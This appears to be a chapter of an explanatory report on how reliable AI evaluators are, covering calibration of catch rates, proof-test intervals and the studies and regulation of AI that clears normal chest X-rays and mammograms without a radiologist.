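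People have to label a *calibration set* of sound and faulty outputs to measure c and w. Lee and colleagues show how to include the uncertainty from that set as well as from the outputs themselves. With 100 faulty and 100 sound outputs in the calibration set, the estimate of 5% would be uncertain by more than five percentage points either way. Most of the uncertainty comes from w, because nearly all outputs are sound and a small error in w changes the estimate a lot. Their rule for dividing the 200 labels would use about 170 sound outputs and 30 faulty ones, but the estimate would still be uncertain by more than four points either way.

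Reading 200 random outputs and counting the faults would give a better estimate than the correction, with an uncertainty of about three percentage points, provided the reader is accurate. Lee and colleagues worked out when human labelling does better than such a correction. They examined seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. None was accurate enough for the correction to do better than human labelling, though a judge on an easier benchmark was. In the running example, the correction would do better if the evaluator wrongly rejected 1% of sound outputs instead of 4%.

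The correction remains valid when the fault rate changes, as long as the evaluator's error rates stay the same, but when the rejection rate falls, those error rates may have changed. If the organisation puts 4.8% into the formula with the old values of c and w, it gets a fault rate of 1% and concludes that the work has improved. If the catch rate has dropped to 20%, the fault rate is still 5%. The organisation therefore has to measure c and w again before it can use the formula to explain a change. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that an organisation needs a good reason to reuse one calibration across different models.

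### How long since the last test

An evaluator that blocks the deletion of customer records, for example, may have reason to do so only once a year, so its rejection rate will be close to zero whether or not it works. Safety systems in chemical plants may also go years without being needed, so engineers run *proof tests*, which simulate an emergency and check that the system responds.

Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing*, explain how the interval between tests determines how far one can rely on such a system. Suppose hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ. The chance that the system has failed by time t after a successful test is

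1 − e^(−λt) ≈ λt

when λt is small. It rises from zero just after a test to λT just before the next one, where T is the interval. On average, the chance that the system fails when needed is therefore

λT / 2

In their example, λ is 1.6 failures per million hours. The same system fails on 0.7% of the occasions when it is needed if it is tested every year, and on 7% if it is tested every ten years.

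Suppose an unnoticed change disables an AI evaluator once every two years on average. If the organisation tests the evaluator every three months, it will be out of action about 6% of the time. Weekly tests cut that to about 0.5%. The evaluator also misses 20% of faults when it is working.

Tests help less if they miss some failures. Green and Bell's examples of such tests include testing a system outside its normal operating conditions and not checking that a valve closes fully. Suppose weekly planted faults would reveal 80% of the ways the evaluator can break, and only a thorough yearly audit would reveal the rest. The evaluator would be broken about 5% of the time, almost entirely because of failures the weekly test can't detect. Varying the planted faults would help more than planting them every day.

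A constant failure rate is also a poor assumption for an evaluator, because an evaluator is most likely to break when someone changes its model, its instructions or the work it receives. It needs a test after each of these changes as well as on a schedule. Green and Bell advise engineers to record the equipment's condition both as they found it and as they left it. For an evaluator, that means recording the catch rate before anyone adjusts the instructions.

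If an evaluator fails a test, everything it has passed since its last successful test is in doubt. With 1,000 outputs a week, testing weekly leaves at most about 1,000 to recheck, while testing quarterly may leave 13,000.

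## When AI clears normal scans without a doctor

In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara won European certification for software that can report a breast-screening scan as normal without a radiologist looking at it. The certificate covers organised screening of the general population and excludes patients with symptoms (Constantin, 2026, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*). The software clears scans it classes as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others.

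Letting AI clear normal scans without a doctor is a clear-only design. The scan corresponds to the output and disease to the fault, so a wrongful acceptance is a missed cancer, which is as serious as most of the mistakes that lead people to choose a reject-only design. Yet researchers have tested clearing on millions of scans, and in some settings the case for it is strong.

### Chest X-rays

This kind of software scores each scan by how suspicious it looks and clears any scan that scores below a threshold. Doctors still read the rest, including many normal scans that look slightly unusual. The developer sets the threshold using past scans with known diagnoses, lowering it until almost every scan with disease scores above it.

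The earlier formula for the fault rate after a check also gives the share of cleared scans that show disease if 1 − w is replaced with the share of normal scans that the software clears.

ChestLink, certified in March 2022, was the first product in Europe allowed to clear normal scans without a doctor. Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application* announces that it may report chest X-rays without abnormalities "without any involvement from a radiologist". According to the company's own figures, given in AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*, the software processed more than 500,000 X-rays in pilots with 99% sensitivity and no clinically relevant errors. The medical-software company Sectra has since bought Oxipit, according to AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit*, and ChestLink is still certified.

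RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays* (2023) summarises a study in which Louis Plesner and colleagues tested ChestLink on the X-rays of 1,529 patients at four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Specialist radiologists who had not seen the software's results judged 429 of the X-rays normal and 1,100 abnormal. ChestLink caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of the normal ones, which is 28% of the normal X-rays but only 7.8% of the total. At that catch rate, doctors would still have had to read more than nine in ten of the X-rays.

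ChestLink also cleared ten abnormal X-rays, so one in 13 of the scans it cleared was abnormal. That share depends on how many patients have abnormal X-rays, which was 72% here. If 5% did, as might happen in a health check, the same software would clear about 27% of all scans, and only one in 600 of those would be abnormal. Most of the ten misses were minor. The one critical finding it missed was a subtle pneumonia, which the hospital's own report had also missed.

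In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test of different software at five NHS hospital sites over a year. The AI's verdicts did not affect anyone's care. Of 63,083 X-rays, the AI called 50,661 abnormal and 12,422 normal. Experts reviewed cases in which the AI and the radiologist's report disagreed, and found 31 clinically significant misses.

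Storey and colleagues put the rate of such misses at 0.05%, or 31 of all 63,083 scans. But that total includes 50,661 scans that the AI called abnormal. Doctors would still have read those, so clearing could not have caused a miss among them. Among the 12,422 scans that nobody would have read, the rate is 0.25%, or one in 400. This higher rate is the one that applies to a patient whose X-ray the AI cleared. For a hospital manager, it means 400 readings saved for each significant miss, or about 13 hours of work if a reading takes two minutes.

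The share of cleared scans that are abnormal can also mislead. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 11 studies, including one of about a million X-rays in India. In that study, the AI cleared 99.8% of the scans, and only one in 1,000 of those was abnormal. But only 0.3% of all the scans were abnormal, and the AI missed a third of them (1,011 of 3,033). When disease is rare, even a poor checker leaves few abnormal scans among those it clears, so a hospital also has to look at the share of abnormal scans the AI catches.

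Across all 11 studies, the pooled catch rate was 97.8%. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical use. However, only two of the studies followed scans as they came in, and the stronger result of the two, a 99.9% catch rate, came from their own study.

### What each threshold costs in mammography

Breast screening in Europe usually requires two radiologists to read every scan, although about 97% of the scans are normal. Clearing normal scans automatically therefore saves much more than it does in a hospital. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, ran Vara's software on old scans from the Norwegian programme. Radiologists had found 5,977 cancers in them. The table shows how many of those cancers the programme would have missed if the AI had cleared the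 least suspicious scans without a radiologist reading them. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Share of scans cleared | Cancers lost | Share of the radiologists' cancers | Extra scans cleared per extra cancer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 0.4% | 24,200 |
| 70% | 107 | 1.8% | 2,400 |
| 80% | 200 | 3.4% | 1,100 |
| 90% | 423 | 7.1% | 460 |

Clearing the first half of the scans misses few cancers, but each further step misses more cancers per scan cleared. If a programme would have two radiologists read 2,000 more scans to find one more cancer, it should clear 70% of the scans but not 80%. Someone has to decide how many extra scans are worth reading to find one more cancer, and the table at least makes that choice explicit.

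Earlier software did worse. In the 2019 feasibility study *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening*, a threshold that cut the reading workload by 47% missed 7% of the cancers. The comparison is rough because that study used a small set of scans, a quarter of which showed cancer.

Another 1,812 women in the Norwegian data developed an *interval cancer*, meaning doctors diagnosed it within two years of a screening that had not found it. If we count these as misses, the two radiologists together found 76.7% of all cancers. If AI had cleared 70% of the scans without a radiologist reading them, they would have found 75.3%.

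For 12 of the 107 lost cancers, though, both radiologists had independently given the scan at least an intermediate level of suspicion. People will find it harder to forgive the AI for clearing those scans than for missing a cancer that a doctor might also have missed. The study also can't show how radiologists would have read the remaining 30% of scans if they had known that the AI had removed the rest.

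### A trial of clearing in Spain

The AITIC trial in Córdoba tested an AI strategy on routine mammograms taken from 31,301 women between 2022 and 2024. Software called Transpara cleared the low-risk scans, and two radiologists read the others with its help. Under this strategy, the radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, which corresponds to about 19,900 scans cleared without a radiologist reading them. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the results, which appeared in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026.

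The radiologists also found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 6.3 under standard double reading. They called back 5.5% of women for further tests, compared with 4.8%. For every 10,000 women, that is ten more cancers found and 70 more women called back, 60 of whom had no cancer.

Clearing a scan can't reveal a cancer, so the higher detection rate must have come from the remaining third of the scans, where the radiologists had the AI's help and perhaps more time. The extra cancers they found there more than made up for any missed in the scans the AI cleared. A programme that let AI clear scans but didn't give radiologists its help with the rest should not expect the same result.

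The rise in call-backs was a surprise, because an earlier simulation on scans from Córdoba, reported by AuntMinnie, had predicted 16.7% fewer. The simulation used three-dimensional mammograms. In the trial, call-backs and detection both stayed about the same on three-dimensional mammograms but rose on ordinary ones. One possible reason for the rise is that radiologists are quicker to suspect something when they know the AI has not cleared a scan.

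Radiologists may have read every woman's scan in the trial. The researchers report that the rise from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 was statistically clear, which it would not be if each strategy had covered half of the women. Both strategies therefore probably assessed the same women, and radiologists would have read the cleared scans as part of the standard strategy. If so, the comparison is more precise, but the trial measured what clearing would have missed, without exposing women to that risk.

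### Clearing compared with a safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, again with Vara's software. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal, but radiologists still read them. It also had a *safety net* that worked in the opposite direction, for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. A radiologist first read the scan without help. If they called one of these scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and they had to decide again.

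The safety net resembles a reject-only design, because the AI can challenge an all-clear but can't issue one. It also avoids a weakness of most such designs, because the radiologist commits to a judgement before seeing the AI's. The table compares findings from the alerts with radiologists' findings among the scans tagged as normal, in the group where at least one radiologist used the AI.

| | Scans tagged as normal | Scans with a safety-net alert |
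|---|---|---|
| Scans | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Women called back | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |

Radiologists found one cancer for every 11 alerts, but only one for every 7,700 scans that the AI had tagged as normal. After reading those tagged scans, they also called back 1,885 women who did not have cancer. If the AI had cleared the tagged scans, these women would have avoided the worry and the extra tests, but 20 others would have had their cancer found later or not at all.

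Eisemann and colleagues simulated leaving the scans that AI tagged as normal unread. When humans read every scan, radiologists with AI support found 17.6% more cancers than those working without AI, and call-backs were 2.5% lower. In the simulation, they found 16.7% more cancers and call-backs were 15.0% lower. The safety net therefore provided most of the benefit in the simulation, and reading the normal scans added little.

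However, radiologists chose when to use the AI, so the researchers had to adjust the comparison statistically. Vara also funded the study and employed some of the researchers. The simulation may understate how many cancers radiologists would find in scans the AI classes as normal. In the group that worked without AI, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software had classed as normal without telling them, or 2.3 per 10,000. Radiologists who could see the tags found 1.3 per 10,000. The tag may have made them look less closely, although they called back about the same share of women. With so few cancers, the difference could also be partly chance. At the higher rate, clearing the 154,891 scans would have missed about 36 cancers instead of 20.

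The GEMINI study in Britain used a stricter safety net. According to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, two people read each scan, and a third settled any disagreement. None of them saw the AI's result. If they decided not to call a woman back but the AI had flagged her scan, two or three senior readers looked at the areas it had marked.

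In Sweden's MASAI trial, one radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with this approach, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. The trial randomly assigned women to the two groups, which makes its evidence stronger than PRAIM's. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial can't show what happens when no one does.

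### Why clearing can be defensible

If the Norwegian programme had let AI clear 70% of its scans, it would have saved about 1.4 million readings. Radiologists in PRAIM spent an average of 39 seconds on each scan that the AI had tagged as normal. At that speed, the programme would have saved about 15,400 hours, or 144 hours for each cancer missed. At PRAIM's slower pace for untagged scans, 144 hours of reading time would be enough for two radiologists to each read the scans of about 3,900 more women. At the Norwegian programme's detection rate, they would find more than 20 cancers.

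This argument depends on what the radiologists do with the time they save. It is strong where a shortage of readers delays diagnoses or limits how many women a screening programme can invite. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the UK has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and that 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Cancers in that queue also go undetected while the X-rays wait. Where there are plenty of readers, letting AI clear normal scans mainly saves money, and the cancers it misses are harder to justify.

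The share of reading time saved is also smaller than the share of scans cleared, because normal scans are quick to read. In PRAIM, clearing 56.7% of the scans would have saved about 43% of the reading time.

A missed cancer counts against clearing scans with AI only to the extent that a doctor would have found it. In British data with more than three years of follow-up, Kelly and colleagues found that the first human reader caught 43.7% of cancers and Google's AI caught 54.1%. Both figures are low partly because some of the cancers were probably not yet visible. Clear-only review did badly in the comparison of the four designs because the evaluator there missed a fifth of all faults, whereas the AI in the Norwegian data would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that doctors had found.

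AI also seems to be better at recognising a normal scan than at deciding whom to call back. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) reports a comparison in which the AI rated 58% of ordinary mammograms as low risk and was about as reliable as radiologists at ruling out cancer. But it would have called back 14% of the women, while the radiologists called back 7.2%. With that software, it makes sense to let the AI clear scans and have a doctor decide whom to call back.

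Screening programmes, unlike courts that detain defendants, can also learn of their mistakes. A missed cancer will usually cause symptoms or be found at a later screening, and a cancer registry can then link the diagnosis to the scan the AI cleared. This feedback takes two years or more. It is much weaker for chest X-rays because no registry records every infection that a hospital missed.

Finally, the programme can adjust the threshold. If too many cancers turn up among cleared scans, it can clear 50% instead of 70% and estimate the extra reading time in advance. A human reader's willingness to call a scan normal is much harder to adjust.

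Clearing is hard to defend without these conditions. In the Copenhagen hospitals most scans were abnormal, so clearing would have saved few readings, and one in every 13 cleared scans would have been abnormal. A patient who comes to a clinic with a lump also has a much higher risk of cancer than a woman at a routine screening and, unlike her, may not be offered another scan in two years. Vara's certificate does not cover such patients.

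### Objections

Nash and colleagues describe how clearing scans without a doctor prevents hospitals from comparing one reader's report with another's, which is a routine check on quality. Hospitals can remedy this by having radiologists read a random sample of the cleared scans, as in the blind audit of an evaluator. At the NHS sites' rate of one significant miss in 400, about 1,200 scans without a miss would be enough to show that the rate is no higher. At the Norwegian rate of about one lost cancer in 6,700 cleared scans, it would take about 20,000. In mammography, a sample can therefore reveal a serious breakdown but not a gradual decline.

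The AI may also behave differently on a different machine. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* found this in a Swiss screening programme. In Norway, the software separated cancers from normal scans somewhat better on Siemens equipment than on GE's. Kelly and colleagues had to reset a threshold because the AI called back too many women, a problem people noticed within weeks. If new images instead looked less suspicious to the AI, it would clear more scans, and nobody would complain.

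Vara's answer is a monitoring system called ATMON, which sets and tracks the threshold at each site, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara nets CE certification for autonomous breast screening AI triage*. Vara adds that the system monitors for new equipment and changes in detection and call-back rates, and returns a site to full human reading if these move outside set limits. Full human reading is a safe fallback, provided the site still has enough radiologists to read every scan. But most of these signals are indirect. If the AI began to clear the wrong scans while still clearing the usual number, the system might not flag the problem until the detection rate had visibly fallen.

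Radiologists would also face a harder caseload. Nash and colleagues expect that a queue without the easy scans would be more tiring and could lead to more errors. Doctors who rarely see a normal scan may become less sure what one looks like, and trainees would get less practice at recognising one. But disease would be less rare in the queue, which should reduce the tendency to miss rare targets. In Norway, the share of scans in the queue with a cancer that radiologists found would rise from 0.6% to 1.9%. Nash and colleagues suggest returning some normal scans to the queue. If a programme returned a tenth of the cleared scans unmarked, they would provide practice and an audit, and the share of scans that nobody reads would fall from 70% to 63%.

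A patient can be ill even when the X-ray looks normal. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may still need a CT scan. Researchers also disagree about what counts as normal, for instance in an elderly patient with a long-standing lung condition or someone who has just had surgery. Whoever sets up such a system therefore has to decide what the AI is certifying. "No abnormality on this image" is narrow enough to test, unlike "nothing wrong with this patient". The doctor who ordered the X-ray also needs a way to ask for a human reading.

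Nobody has settled who is responsible for a mistake. The instructions for existing products usually hold the doctor responsible for the decision, which makes little sense if no doctor saw the scan. Nash and colleagues report that some people would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital.

In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents supported the use of AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. More might support it if the choice were between an AI's report today and a doctor's report in a month, but a health service can't assume so. It would at least have to label the AI's reports and let patients choose a human reader, which Article 22 of the GDPR may require anyway. It would also have to keep enough radiologists for the patients who chose one.

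### What the rules allow

In the European Union, a company may sell such software once it has the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. ChestLink and Vara's software are both in Class IIb, which MedTech Dive describes as medium to high risk. Screening programmes don't have to use software that has the mark, and their own guidelines may forbid it. In Germany, where more than half of the screening programme uses Vara's products, a binding guideline requires two radiologists to read every scan, according to Eisemann and colleagues. Vara does not expect programmes to adopt the new mode at once.

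Vara says that ATMON helps it meet the AI Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems, although the EU has postponed those rules. On this reading, people can oversee an AI by watching its overall performance and stepping in if that performance changes, without examining each case. A regulator that accepted this reading for mammograms would find it harder to require a human signature for less dangerous decisions.

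Two recent decisions by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concern software that assists doctors. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that in September the agency cleared a program that helps detect and locate abnormalities on chest X-rays. *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) describes Aidoc's program, which writes a preliminary report. Breakthrough designation is meant to speed up the FDA's review of a product and does not allow the company to sell it.

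British law is stricter because the regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report, which makes autonomous reporting illegal. Nash and colleagues, who explained this in April 2026, propose that regulators, radiologists and patients agree on the safety standards that would justify changing the law. Meanwhile, British researchers are testing a smaller step, in which AI replaces the second of the two human readers of a mammogram. The trial involves 700,000 women at 30 screening sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).
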